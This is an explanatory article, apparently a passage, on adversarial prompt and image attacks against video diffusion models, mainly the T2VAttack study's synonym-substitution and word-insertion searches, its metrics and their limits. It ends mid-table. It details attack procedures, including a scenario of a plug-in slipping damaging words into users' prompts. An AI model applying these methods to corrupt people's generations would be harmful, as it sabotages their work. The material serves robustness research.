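# Adversarial attacks on the text conditioning of video diffusion models

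## How does a text prompt control a video diffusion model, and what is an attack on it?

A video diffusion model generates a video by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of a few dozen steps. A text-to-video (T2V) model works from a written prompt alone, while an image-to-video (I2V) model works from a starting image, usually with a prompt. In both, a language model turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) that influence every denoising step. This process is called text conditioning.

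An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen because it causes a large change in the output, and an adversarial attack is the procedure for finding one. Attacks on text conditioning change the prompt or the image that accompanies it. A successful attack makes the video lose its subject, stop moving, or look as if it came from a different prompt. Researchers have studied such attacks on image generators since at least 2023. For video, *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the direct evidence on prompts. It covers attacks on four openly available models: ModelScope from Alibaba, CogVideoX from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, Open-Sora from HPC-AI Tech, and HunyuanVideo from Tencent. Wan, another Alibaba model, is important in work on altered images.

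### From words to frames

One prompt in that study is "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris". *On-device Sora* (2025), a paper about running video models on phones, describes three stages in turning such a prompt into a video: embedding the text, generating a compressed video, and decoding it into frames.

In the first stage, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder, a pretrained language model, then computes one vector per token, and these vectors together form the prompt embedding. The vector for a word such as "drinking" also depends on the words around it, so editing one word can change the vectors of other words. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo can also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before it is encoded, which matters for defence.

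The second stage, which does most of the computing, works on a compressed representation called the latent, because a video contains too many pixels to process directly. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and restore it, defines this representation. *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes how ModelScope represents a colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels as a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, so a 16-frame clip takes about 65,000 numbers instead of 3.1 million. CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo also compress along the time axis, by a factor of four.

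To train the denoising network, developers take the latent of a real video, $z_0$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. Huang, Amgain and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prompt Stealing Attacks against Synthetic Video*, whose own subject is the recovery of prompts from published videos, write the mixture at step $t$ as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

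where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that later values of $t$ mean more noise and less video. The network's prediction is $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. Here $\theta$ stands for its weights and $c$ for the prompt embedding, and training reduces the average squared gap between the predicted noise and the true noise. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise and removes the predicted noise bit by bit, over 50 steps by default in ModelScope. Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo use a newer variant, flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise toward video, but $c$ enters the prediction in the same way.

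The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into frames. It receives no text, so the words "panda" and "Paris" can affect the frames only through $c$ during denoising.

Huang and colleagues point out that the video depends jointly on the prompt, the starting noise and the model. They found that the same prompt with new noise gives a different layout and different motion. So a change in the video is not enough to show that changing a word in the prompt had an effect.

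### Text encoders and attention

Video diffusion models use three families of text encoder. ModelScope uses CLIP's text encoder, which was trained together with an image encoder so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. CogVideoX and Open-Sora use T5, a language model trained on text, and Wan uses umT5, a multilingual version of T5. HunyuanVideo uses a large language model that can also process images. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's report on the model, justifies this choice with the developers' own comparisons: the encoder aligns text with images better than T5 does, and it describes detail better and handles more complex reasoning than CLIP.

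Encoders also differ in how much text they can take in. CLIP's encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which is plenty for the panda prompt but too few for the paragraph-long descriptions commonly used with newer models. For this reason, another large video model, described in *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), pairs a CLIP encoder with a language model that has no length limit.

T5's encoder lets every token draw on every other token, whereas HunyuanVideo's language model is causal, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In a purely causal encoder, a word placed at the front of the prompt can therefore change every vector after it, while a word added at the end leaves the earlier vectors unchanged. Tencent's engineers compensated by adding a small bidirectional network after the language model, so in HunyuanVideo later words can still affect the vectors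 of earlier ones.

The embedding then has to reach the video. ModelScope and Open-Sora do this with cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=hW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

The matrix $h$ holds the current features of the video, one row per location, and $c$ holds the prompt embedding, one row per token. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every location against every token, and the softmax turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each location then receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. A location in the middle of the frame might draw mainly on "panda" and one in the background on "cafe". Because the weights add up to one, raising one token's weight at a location lowers the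 total weight of the others.

In ModelScope, cross-attention is in the layers that process each frame separately. The layers that relate one frame to the next use only video features, so the word "drinking" affects motion indirectly, through its effect on the individual frames.

Newer transformers tend to replace cross-attention with joint attention. *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng et al., 2024) puts the text vectors and the video vectors end to end in a single sequence and lets every element attend to every other. The formula stays the same, except that $Q$, $K$ and $V$ all come from the combined sequence. Text and video vectors differ in numerical scale, so each kind gets its own normalisation. The text vectors change from layer to layer as they absorb information from the half-finished video, whereas under cross-attention every layer receives the same $c$. HunyuanVideo processes text and video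 in separate streams for 20 blocks, then as one sequence for 40 more. It also adds a single CLIP vector summarising the whole prompt to the signal that encodes the current denoising step.

| Model | Text encoder | How the text reaches the video |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope (2023) | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Cross-attention |
| Open-Sora 1.2 (2024) | T5 | Cross-attention |
| CogVideoX (2024) | T5 | Joint attention over one sequence |
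| HunyuanVideo (2024) | Multimodal language model, plus a CLIP summary vector | Separate streams, then one sequence |
| Wan (2025) | umT5 | Cross-attention |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, plus Glyph-ByT5 for lettering | Separate streams |

The last row comes from *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025). This model uses newer encoders, and results for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

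### Classifier-free guidance

Attention alone tends to leave the prompt with too little influence, so nearly all of these models amplify it during sampling. Classifier-free guidance is the usual rule. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Huang and colleagues:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

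Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt embedding, $\varnothing$ is the embedding of an empty text, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the prediction the sampler uses, and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w=1$ the sampler uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the sampler amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the prediction.

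A larger guidance scale pushes the video further in whatever direction the prompt gives, whether or not that direction is correct. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) tests a larger scale on prompts that the video model Mochi often gets wrong. For rare combinations, such as a snowy beach with waves, the failure rate fell from 47.2% to 29.7%. For negations, such as a highway with no vehicles, the larger scale repaired 17.1% of the failures, fewer than the 25.0% repaired by generating again from new noise. For events that must happen late in the clip, the larger scale made no detectable difference to the failure rate (49.5% before, 52.7% after).

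To find out why, they measured how far adding the difficult phrase to the prompt moves the network's prediction, as a share of how far the whole prompt moves it. Failed negations moved the prediction more than successful ones, which suggests that the words "no vehicles" push the sample toward vehicles. The correlations are modest, from 0.09 to 0.29, but have the same sign on all three models. The first quarter of the denoising steps was enough to rank prompts almost as well as the full run, so the steps that matter for whether something appears seem to come early.

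No attacker altered these prompts, though they came from test sets written to provoke failure. They show that a T2V model can drop part of a request without being attacked, so an attack has to do damage beyond that. The formula also implies that guidance offers no protection, because if an altered word moves $c$ in a harmful direction, a large $w$ multiplies that movement too.

### Adding an image

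An I2V model must also take an image as input, and developers handle this in several ways. For CogVideoX, Yang and colleagues encode the image with the video autoencoder and stack the result onto the noisy latent as extra channels, so the denoiser sees the clean image at every step. They also add heavy noise to the image during training, because users' photographs look different from the first frames of training videos. *Open-Sora* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead inserts the image as a frame of the video and labels that frame with timestep 0, which marks it as already free of noise. The network then fills in the other frames around it.

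Wan sends the image down two routes at once. Long, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Immune2V*, describe the first as a dummy video, made of the image followed by blank frames, which the autoencoder compresses into a latent that fixes structure and detail. On the second route an image encoder extracts vectors that represent the content of the picture, and these enter the cross-attention layers alongside the text. There the model adds the two results:

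$$F_{\text{out}} = F_{\text{text}} + F_{\text{img}}$$

$F_{\text{text}}$ is the attention output for the prompt and $F_{\text{img}}$ is the one for the image. HunyuanVideo 1.5 has a similar pair of routes, and its image vectors come from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. In designs like these, a photograph of a panda supplies the first frame and also contributes to the same sum as the prompt, which is why a tampered image can compete with the text.

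### The attack as an optimisation problem

Li and colleagues define an attack on the prompt as follows:

$$\max_{X'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(X)),\,f(G(X'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(X,X')\ \ge\ \kappa$$

$X$ is the original prompt, $X'$ is the changed prompt, and $G$ is the model, so $G(X)$ is the video for $X$. The function $f$ scores one aspect of a video's quality, such as how well it matches the original prompt or how much motion it has. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the drop in that score, $f(G(X)) - f(G(X'))$. The function $g$ measures how similar the two prompts are, and $\kappa$ is the least similarity allowed. Because the original video stays fixed, the attacker looks for the permitted prompt whose video scores lowest.

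Without the constraint, the problem would be trivial, because anyone can get rid of the panda by asking for a bicycle. Li and colleagues give another example from their prompt set, "two pandas discussing an academic paper". If "pandas" becomes "women", a video of two women correctly follows the changed prompt, so they would not count it as a successful attack. Whether an attack counts as successful therefore depends heavily on $g$.

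The limit set by $g$ and $\kappa$ is called the perturbation budget. For changes to words, Li and colleagues use two similarity measures and a cap. Semantic similarity compares vectors that a separate language model computes for the original and altered prompts. Formal similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance, so substituting one of the nine words in the panda prompt lowers it by about 0.11 if edits are counted by words. The cap is three substituted words or, in their other method, one inserted word. Changing "drinking" to "drink" is well within these limits, yet it removed the panda from CogVideoX's video. Neither similarity score guarantees that a person would think the two prompts mean the same thing.

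The budget is simpler for images. If $\delta$ is the pattern added to the picture, the condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta$ means that no colour value may change by more than $\eta$. With $\eta = 8/255$, for instance, each value can shift by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which is hard to see. Text has no real counterpart. Anyone who compares two prompts will notice a changed word, so an "imperceptible" change to a prompt, as the literature uses the term, can only be one that looks unremarkable.

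An attacker's search method depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and must search by trial and error. Black-box attacks on video are slow because each trial, or query, requires generating a complete video. Yang and colleagues timed the smaller CogVideoX model at 49 seconds for a six-second clip on a data-centre GPU, so sixty queries would take about 50 minutes. Li and colleagues report that HunyuanVideo takes up to 50 minutes per video at its highest quality, and at that rate sixty queries would take about two days. They used two-second clips at low resolution to keep their own experiments practical.

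The standard white-box method for images is projected gradient descent, which repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\eta,\,\eta]}\big(\delta + a\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value by a small fixed amount $a$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, a step called projection. A few dozen to a few hundred rounds are usually enough on ordinary image networks. Memory is an obstacle on video models, so Long and colleagues had to restrict one of their gradient measurements to the first 13 frames.

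This method is hard to apply to prompts because there is no word halfway between "drinking" and "drink". An attacker can follow the gradient through the space of prompt embeddings, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any word. Huang and colleagues describe one workaround, which is to replace each vector with that of the nearest token in the vocabulary before each loss computation. Li and colleagues instead try real words and keep the most damaging one, which requires no gradients.

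Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack pushes the video away from the prompt and accepts any failure. A targeted attack pushes it toward content the attacker chose in advance, by minimising a loss that measures the distance to that content. The two types can overlap. Long and colleagues write their objective in the targeted form, but they only want to spoil the output, so their target is a ruined video, for example one with every value at zero.

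Both kinds of attack test whether a model still follows a harmless request, unlike prompts meant to get past a content filter.

### Who might change the input

Li and colleagues' first concern is third-party software, which users' prompts often pass through on the way to a model. An autocomplete plug-in, for example, could insert a harmful word that looks natural. They present this as a scenario and cite no incident. A plug-in that had to generate dozens of videos before each suggestion would be far too slow, so its author would need to prepare the substitutions beforehand or find words that do damage across many prompts.

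A tester who probes a model before release doesn't have this difficulty. Testers own the model or have permission to query it, can wait two days for a result, and don't need to deceive anyone. They use the similarity constraint instead to keep test prompts close to what real users might type by accident, such as "drink" for "drinking".

In the third case, the person who perturbs the input is defending against someone who uses the model. Someone who posts a photograph may want to stop strangers from animating it into a fake video with an I2V model, and can add an adversarial pattern to the picture before uploading it. Long and colleagues call this immunization. The protector's task is harder than a tester's, because the protector has to add the pattern without knowing which prompt or model the stranger will use.

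## How is the damage to a video measured?

Li and colleagues measure damage with two separate scores, one for how far the video departs from what the user asked for and one for how much of its motion disappears. A program has to do the scoring because an attack compares dozens of candidate videos for each prompt, too many for people to rate. They also report these scores as the study's results, so the meaning of those results depends on what the scores actually measure.

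### The semantic score

For content, the study uses ViCLIP, a pair of encoders trained on ten million videos with descriptions, so that a video and a text that fits it receive similar vectors. The objective is

$$f_s=\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(X),\,E_v(G(X'))\big)$$

As before, $X$ is the original prompt and $G(X')$ is the video generated from the changed prompt $X'$. $E_t$ and $E_v$ are ViCLIP's text and video encoders, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors they produce. It is near 1 when the prompt and video match closely and near 0 when they are unrelated.

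ViCLIP compares the video with the original prompt because that is what the user wanted. If it used the tampered prompt $X'$ instead, a video that matched $X'$ exactly would appear undamaged. But the score can also fall when the model follows the text it received. For example, one attack in the study puts "murrelet", a kind of seabird, in front of "a koala bear playing piano in the forest". If the model draws a seabird, the score falls even though the seabird was in the prompt. Distinguishing this from a failure to follow the prompt would also require measuring the similarity between the video and $X'$.

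ViCLIP's raw cosines are small even for good videos, so Li and colleagues divide them by 0.364 and multiply by 100 to get the semantic score. ModelScope's videos average 81.1 before any attack, a raw cosine of about 0.295 (0.811 × 0.364). After one of the attacks they average 56.0, or about 0.204, so the 25-point drop is a change of about 0.09 in the cosine.

The two ends of the scale come from *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for video generators. For each test prompt, *VBench* retrieved the five real clips with the most similar captions from a large video collection. The top of the scale is 0.364, the score of the best clip, and the bottom is 0, the lowest score for clips of random noise. The average real clip scored 0.341, which is 94 on the scaled version. The scale has no reference point for a well-made video of the wrong subject, so a score of 56 can't be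 read as "about half right".

### The temporal score

For motion, the objective is

$$f_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\rho\big(G(X')_\tau,\;G(X')_{\tau+1}\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of frames, $G(X')_\tau$ is frame number $\tau$, and $\rho$ is the intensity of the optical flow between two neighbouring frames. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel has moved from one frame to the next, and the study obtains it from a neural network called RAFT. No prompt appears in the formula. A frozen video has zero flow whatever it shows, and for this attack it is the ideal outcome.

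Li and colleagues clamp the flow to the range from 0 to 10 and rescale it to a temporal score out of 100. A flow of 4.5 scores 45. Any flow above 10 scores 100, so an attack that cut a video's flow from 24 to 12 would not change the score.

The score also depends on the number of frames, and much less on resolution or the number of denoising steps. On HunyuanVideo, the average score rose from 35.1 with 17 frames to 72.2 with 49, but was only 72.5 with 97. Adding up more pairs of frames would explain the rise and the clamp would explain the plateau, though the model may also put more movement into longer clips. The study therefore fixes every clip at two seconds, but that still means 16 frames for ModelScope and CogVideoX and 49 for the other two models, so the score is safer for comparing one model before and after an attack than for ranking models against each other.

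A score can also be low when nothing has stopped moving. Li and colleagues noticed that some of their attacks on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo shrank the moving object or calmed the background, while the object kept moving. VBench's measure of motion, called dynamic degree, is probably less affected by this because it averages only the fastest-moving 5% of pixels, so that small objects count. It then classes each video as dynamic or static. According to *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026), a video is dynamic if the number of frame pairs whose average exceeds a threshold is at least a quarter of the number of frames. The threshold is 6 pixels for a frame whose shorter side is 256 pixels, and it rises proportionally for larger frames. *WorldArena* (2026) keeps the threshold that grows with frame size but turns the result into a smooth score between 0 and 1,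 which avoids both a yes-or-no verdict and a hard ceiling.

Camera movement raises all of these scores. A camera that pans across a motionless dog produces plenty of flow. *Autoregressive View Model* (2026) describes a measure from the WorldScore benchmark that deals with this by comparing the flow inside the region that should move according to the prompt with the flow outside it.

High flow doesn't always mean good motion. *GeoFlow* (2026) presents a method for making generated scenes geometrically consistent, which cut average flow from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels. If the two studies computed flow in the same way, that would be a loss of 43 points out of 100 on a scale clamped at 10 pixels. Yet the method was meant to improve the videos. According to the paper, high flow in videos from ordinary generators often comes from drifting textures, wobbling backgrounds and objects that change shape. RAFT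 also makes mistakes on frames that don't fit together. So part of a drop in the temporal score could come from losing flicker that no viewer would miss, and an attack that made motion jerky could even raise the score.

### Stopping the motion but keeping the scene

An attack on motion can also wreck the content. If a prompt for a running dog produces a still picture of a microwave, the temporal score records a success, but the experiment has shown little about how the model handles motion. Li and colleagues tested this on ModelScope by adding a second term to the objective:

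$$\hat f_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\rho\big(G(X')_\tau,\;G(X')_{\tau+1}\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(SG(X)),\,E_v(G(X'))\big)$$

$SG(X)$ is a frozen version of the original video, made by repeating its middle frame. Minimising $\hat f_t$ now steers the search towards videos that have little flow and also resemble this frozen original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the resemblance counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary attack.

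| $\lambda$ | Temporal score after the attack (45.2 before) | Similarity to the original video (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 83.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 86.2 |

The ordinary attack changed the content considerably, but the search could recover more than half of the lost similarity and still remove 85% of the motion. This is decent evidence that ModelScope's motion can fail without the scene failing too.

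The similarity figure of 86.2 is hard to interpret, because a frozen copy of the original video might not reach 100, and neither might a second video generated from the unchanged prompt with new starting noise. The figure also comes from the same kind of video encoder that the search was optimising. ModelScope is the oldest of the four models and had the least motion to lose.

### How far the prompt has moved, and what the search costs

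The damage only counts if the two similarity measures show that the prompt has barely changed. Semantic similarity is the cosine between the vectors that a small sentence-embedding model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) gives the two prompts. The edit distance behind formal similarity is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one prompt into the other. Adding one word to a ten-word prompt takes one edit, and the longer prompt has eleven words, so formal similarity is

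$$1-\frac{1}{11}\approx 0.91$$

The study reports a score of 0.91 for its insertion attack on content and 0.86 for its insertion attack on motion, which is the score for adding one word to a six-word prompt. The difference comes from the shorter prompts in the motion set, not from how noticeable the added word is. A misspelled insertion such as "dIffsuer" averages 0.91, the same as the correctly spelled "diffuser", though a reader would surely notice the misspelling. Swapping two words counts as two edits and scores 0.82, even if the sentence still reads well.

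Sentence embeddings aren't much better at detecting a change of meaning. In the ModelScope tests, adding a random word to the front of a prompt gave a semantic similarity of 0.89, and so did deleting the prompt's most important word. Replacing that word with a random one gave 0.82, and the attack that replaces up to three words with dictionary synonyms averaged 0.81. By this measure, the synonyms change the prompt about as much as the single random word does.

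Some of the synonyms are poor. In one attack on HunyuanVideo's motion, "a car slowing down to stop" became "a railway slow down to end". A railway doesn't move, so a still video would be a fair response to the new prompt, but the temporal score would count it as damage.

The study measures how much work an attack takes by counting queries, because generating the videos takes up nearly all of the time and the count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware. The insertion attack uses 64 queries per prompt by default. The substitution attack has to use some of its queries to find out which words matter, by removing each word in turn and generating a video without it. The reported count includes these queries.

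### The test prompts

VBench has about 100 prompts for each of 16 aspects of video quality, from the colour of objects to the smoothness of motion. Li and colleagues chose not to use it unmodified because models already fail on many of its prompts, and an attack can't visibly damage a video that would be bad anyway.

The candidate prompts for T2VAttackBench came from VBench and from GPT-4o, which wrote more in the same style in response to one request for rich visual content and another for a lot of movement. Each of the four victim models generated videos for all the prompts, and the prompts were then ranked for each model by ViCLIP similarity and by motion. Only prompts near the top for all four models were kept. This left 105 prompts for testing content, such as "a squirrel eating a burger", and 52 for testing motion, such as "a train speeding down the tracks".

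The filtering raised scores substantially. CogVideoX's average temporal score was 46.8 on VBench's prompts and 45.8 on the new ones from GPT-4o, but 83.6 on the final set. ModelScope's semantic score rose from 72.6 on VBench's prompts to 81.1 on the final set. Results on T2VAttackBench therefore describe prompts that these models handle unusually well, where scores have more room to drop, and shouldn't be read as the expected damage for an average user's prompt.

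I also expect the filter to inflate the starting scores a little, but how much depends on a detail of the procedure.

A video's score depends partly on the random noise it started from, so filtering prompts by their videos' scores favors prompts whose videos happened to turn out well. If those same videos then served as the baseline, new videos from the unaltered prompts would tend to score lower even without an attack.

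The sets are also less varied than their size suggests. Six of the 52 motion prompts describe an animal "running to join a herd of its kind", and four more describe a vehicle "accelerating to gain speed". At least one, "a car stuck in traffic during rush hour", calls for little motion.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the attacked videos and no check with a second automatic scorer. This matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark because the search keeps whichever video gets the lowest ViCLIP score, and a low score can mean either a bad video or a scoring error. ViCLIP is also used to score the outcome, so these errors count as successful attacks.

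The main support for ViCLIP comes from VBench. Huang, He and colleagues showed people pairs of videos that different models had made from the same prompt, and asked which was better on one specific quality. They then compared each model's win rate in these human judgments with its win rate under the automatic score. The correlation was 93% for ViCLIP's measure of how well a video matches its prompt, and 82% for dynamic degree. Both figures come from only four models, with each model's results averaged over many videos, whereas an attack succeeds or fails on a single video. The 82% also applies to VBench's rule for classifying videos as dynamic or static, not to the summed flow that T2VAttack uses.

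A very low ViCLIP score doesn't prove that the subject is missing from a video. CogVideo, the predecessor of CogVideoX and one of the four models, won 0.2% of its comparisons according to ViCLIP but 14.5% according to people. Its average ViCLIP cosine was 0.077, which would be a semantic score of 21. Yet on another set of VBench prompts, an object detector found the requested object in 73% of CogVideo's frames. When the VBench team replaced ViCLIP with CLIP, which scores single frames, CogVideo scored 0.278 and the other three video models scored between 0.308 and 0.330. CogVideo needed its prompts in Chinese, so translation may have affected its scores.

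ViCLIP is even weaker on events. *TC-Bench* (2024) tests prompts that require something to change during the clip, and finds that ViCLIP's scores correlate poorly with human judgement of the results. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also notes that CLIP-based scores, which measure similarity between text and images, do not directly test the order of events. The semantic score is therefore more reliable when an attack removes a panda than when it changes what the panda does.

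Human raters don't fully agree with each other either. In *FETV* (2023), the rank correlation between raters on how well a video fits its text ran from about 0.60 to 0.78, where 1 would mean they ranked the videos identically. An automatic score is unlikely to agree with human raters much more closely than that on single videos.

Studies disagree on whether videos with more measured motion get higher human ratings. *EvalCrafter* (2023) found a rank correlation of −0.43 between a flow score and human ratings of motion, so videos with more flow tended to get lower ratings. *MSVBench* (2026) found a correlation of +0.53 between VBench's dynamic degree and ratings of motion quality on newer, multi-shot videos. The two studies used different videos, measures and questions, and flow from flickering artefacts may explain some of the negative correlation. Neither result supports treating a given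 loss of flow as an equal loss of quality.

VBench's other scores for change over time wouldn't fill the gap. A static video gets the maximum scores for subject and background consistency, so a successful attack on motion could raise those scores. *WorldJen* (2026) reports that they cluster around 0.97 to 0.99 on modern generators. *HuM-Eval* (2026) compared VBench's smoothness score with expert ratings of videos of people and found rank correlations of only 0.27 to 0.30. A smoothness score from a rival suite, VMBench, reached about 0.50.

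Newer evaluators use large vision-language models, which can answer questions about a video. The best of six video scorers in *VI-Bench* (2026) had a linear correlation of 0.69 with human scores. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots, scored four aspects of its videos with one vision-language model and then again with a model from a different family, a kind of check that T2VAttack lacks. The ranking of the 14 video systems hardly changed, but the scores of individual videos were less stable, especially for physical plausibility.

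A similar check on T2VAttack would be fairly easy. Li and colleagues have published their prompts, generated videos and evaluation scripts, so another team could show the videos to human raters, or run a different scorer on them, without regenerating them.

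## How much can one changed word alter the video?

One added word can remove much of a video's content or nearly all of its motion if the attacker searches for the right word. Li and colleagues tried 64 random words in front of each test prompt and kept the most damaging one. Open-Sora's average semantic score fell from 80.1 to 50.0, and ModelScope's average temporal score fell from 45.2 to 3.4. Both of HunyuanVideo's scores fell less. These figures probably overstate the word's own effect, because the researchers generated 64 videos for each prompt and counted only the worst.

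### Replacing words with synonyms

The study's substitution attack, T2VAttack-S, adapts TextFooler, an earlier method for fooling programs that classify text. It first works out which words the video depends on. For each word $x_i$ in the prompt $X$, it generates a video with that word missing and computes an importance score:

$$s_i=f(G(X))-f(G(X_{\setminus x_i}))$$

As before, $G$ is the video model and $f$ is the semantic or temporal score. $X_{\setminus x_i}$ is the prompt with $x_i$ replaced by a marker for an unknown word. "A panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" has nine words, so this stage requires generating nine videos. Words whose removal lowers the score by many points, as removing "panda" presumably would, go to the top of the list.

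The attack then looks up synonyms for the top word in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It skips function words such as "in" and drops candidates that are a different part of speech or whose similarity to the original word is below 0.8. It generates a video for each remaining candidate. If any video scores below a threshold (50 for content, 10 for motion), the search stops. If several do, the attack picks the prompt most similar to the original, even if another did more damage. If none does, the search moves to the next word on the list, stopping after three replacements.

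Because of this stopping rule, the method could achieve larger losses than those reported. In tests on ModelScope, lowering the threshold for content from 50 to 30 raised the average loss from 24.4 to 29.4 points, and raising it to 70 cut the loss to 17.4. Allowing up to three replacements instead of one raised the loss from 16.1 to 24.4 points and the average number of queries per prompt from 22.3 to 34.3. Relaxing the similarity limit from 0.9 to 0.5 added only 1.3 points to the loss, because most of WordNet's candidates are already close to the original word.

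### Adding a word at the front

The insertion attack, T2VAttack-I, adds one word to the front of the prompt without changing the user's words or needing to identify which of them matter. It draws random words from a list of 74,495 correctly spelled English words, taken from the vocabulary of a language tool called GloVe. It generates a video with each word and keeps the word that gives the lowest score. By default it tries 64 words, which takes 64 queries.

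The same budget can also pay for two added words. The attacker tries $q_1$ first words, keeps the $k_1$ most damaging, and then tries $q_2$ second words with each of those. The total number of queries is

$$Q=q_1+k_1\,q_2$$

The attacker tries 16 first words, keeps four, and tries 12 second words with each, for a total of $16+4\times 12=64$ queries. On ModelScope, this search lowered the semantic score by 29.8 points, compared with 25.1 for adding one word with the same number of queries. Keeping only the best first word and using the other 48 queries on the second gave almost the same result, a drop of 30.1 points.

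A variant called T2VAttack-I++ misspells the winning word. It makes 16 random changes to the word's letters, such as swapping, doubling or dropping a letter or switching its case, and generates a video for each version, bringing the total to 80 queries. In one example, "diffuser a cyclist racing through a bustling city" becomes "dIffsuer a cyclist racing through a bustling city". The misspelling is meant to make the added word harder for a human reader to understand, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that software can detect and correct such misspellings.

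### What happened on the four models

Li and colleagues ran all three attacks on the 105 content prompts and 52 motion prompts of their benchmark, using two-second clips. The table gives average scores before and after each attack. Lower scores mean more damage.

| Model | Score | Before | Synonyms | Added word | Misspelled word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Semantic | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
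| CogVideoX | Semantic | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 62.3 |
| Open-Sora | Semantic | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 60.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | Semantic | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| ModelScope | Temporal | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 16.9 |
| CogVideoX | Temporal | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 33.3 |
| Open-Sora | Temporal | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | Temporal | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 50.0 |

Motion (temporal) scores fell more than content (semantic) scores. The added word lowered the temporal score by more than 90% on ModelScope and Open-Sora, while no attack lowered a semantic score by more than 38%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though, because a clear video of the wrong subject can still score well above 0 for content.

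HunyuanVideo was the most robust model against added words, losing 21.4 points of semantic score and 29.9 of temporal score. Li and colleagues attribute this to its prompt rewriting. Its advantage largely disappeared against synonyms, which lowered its semantic score by 24.2 points, compared with 24.4 for ModelScope. Synonyms degraded its motion proportionally less than the other models' motion, even though the attack made larger changes. The altered motion prompts for HunyuanVideo had the lowest average similarity to the originals in the study, 0.69 by meaning and 0.64 by form. For a prompt of about six words, 0.64 corresponds to about two replaced words.

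The study reports averages without error margins, so small gaps between models may not be meaningful. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. The study includes no commercial service and no version of Wan.

Computing time also limited the settings at which the models ran. The default insertion attack needs $157\times 64=10{,}048$ videos per model, or about 40,000 for all four. At its highest quality, HunyuanVideo takes up to 50 minutes per video, so its share alone would take nearly a year on one machine. Li and colleagues used consumer graphics cards (NVIDIA RTX 3090s) and ran HunyuanVideo across two of them at 512 × 320 pixels, with its weights rounded to eight bits. They used 25 denoising steps for every model. Resolution and step count barely affect HunyuanVideo's scores without an attack, but an attack might do more or less damage at full quality.

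The paper may have swapped the resolutions for ModelScope and CogVideoX. It lists ModelScope at 720 × 480 pixels and CogVideoX at 256 × 256, but ModelScope's developers describe a model for 256 × 256 frames, and CogVideoX's usual size is 720 × 480. If the listed resolutions are correct, both models ran well outside their normal settings, where they may be easier to disturb.

### Which edits do the most damage

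Li and colleagues compared four basic operations at five places in the prompt on ModelScope to find out what kind of edit matters. Here an insertion adds a random word, a substitution replaces a word with a random one rather than a synonym, and reordering swaps two words. The table gives the average loss of semantic score.

| Edit | First word | Middle | Last | Random place | Most important word |
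|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 25.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
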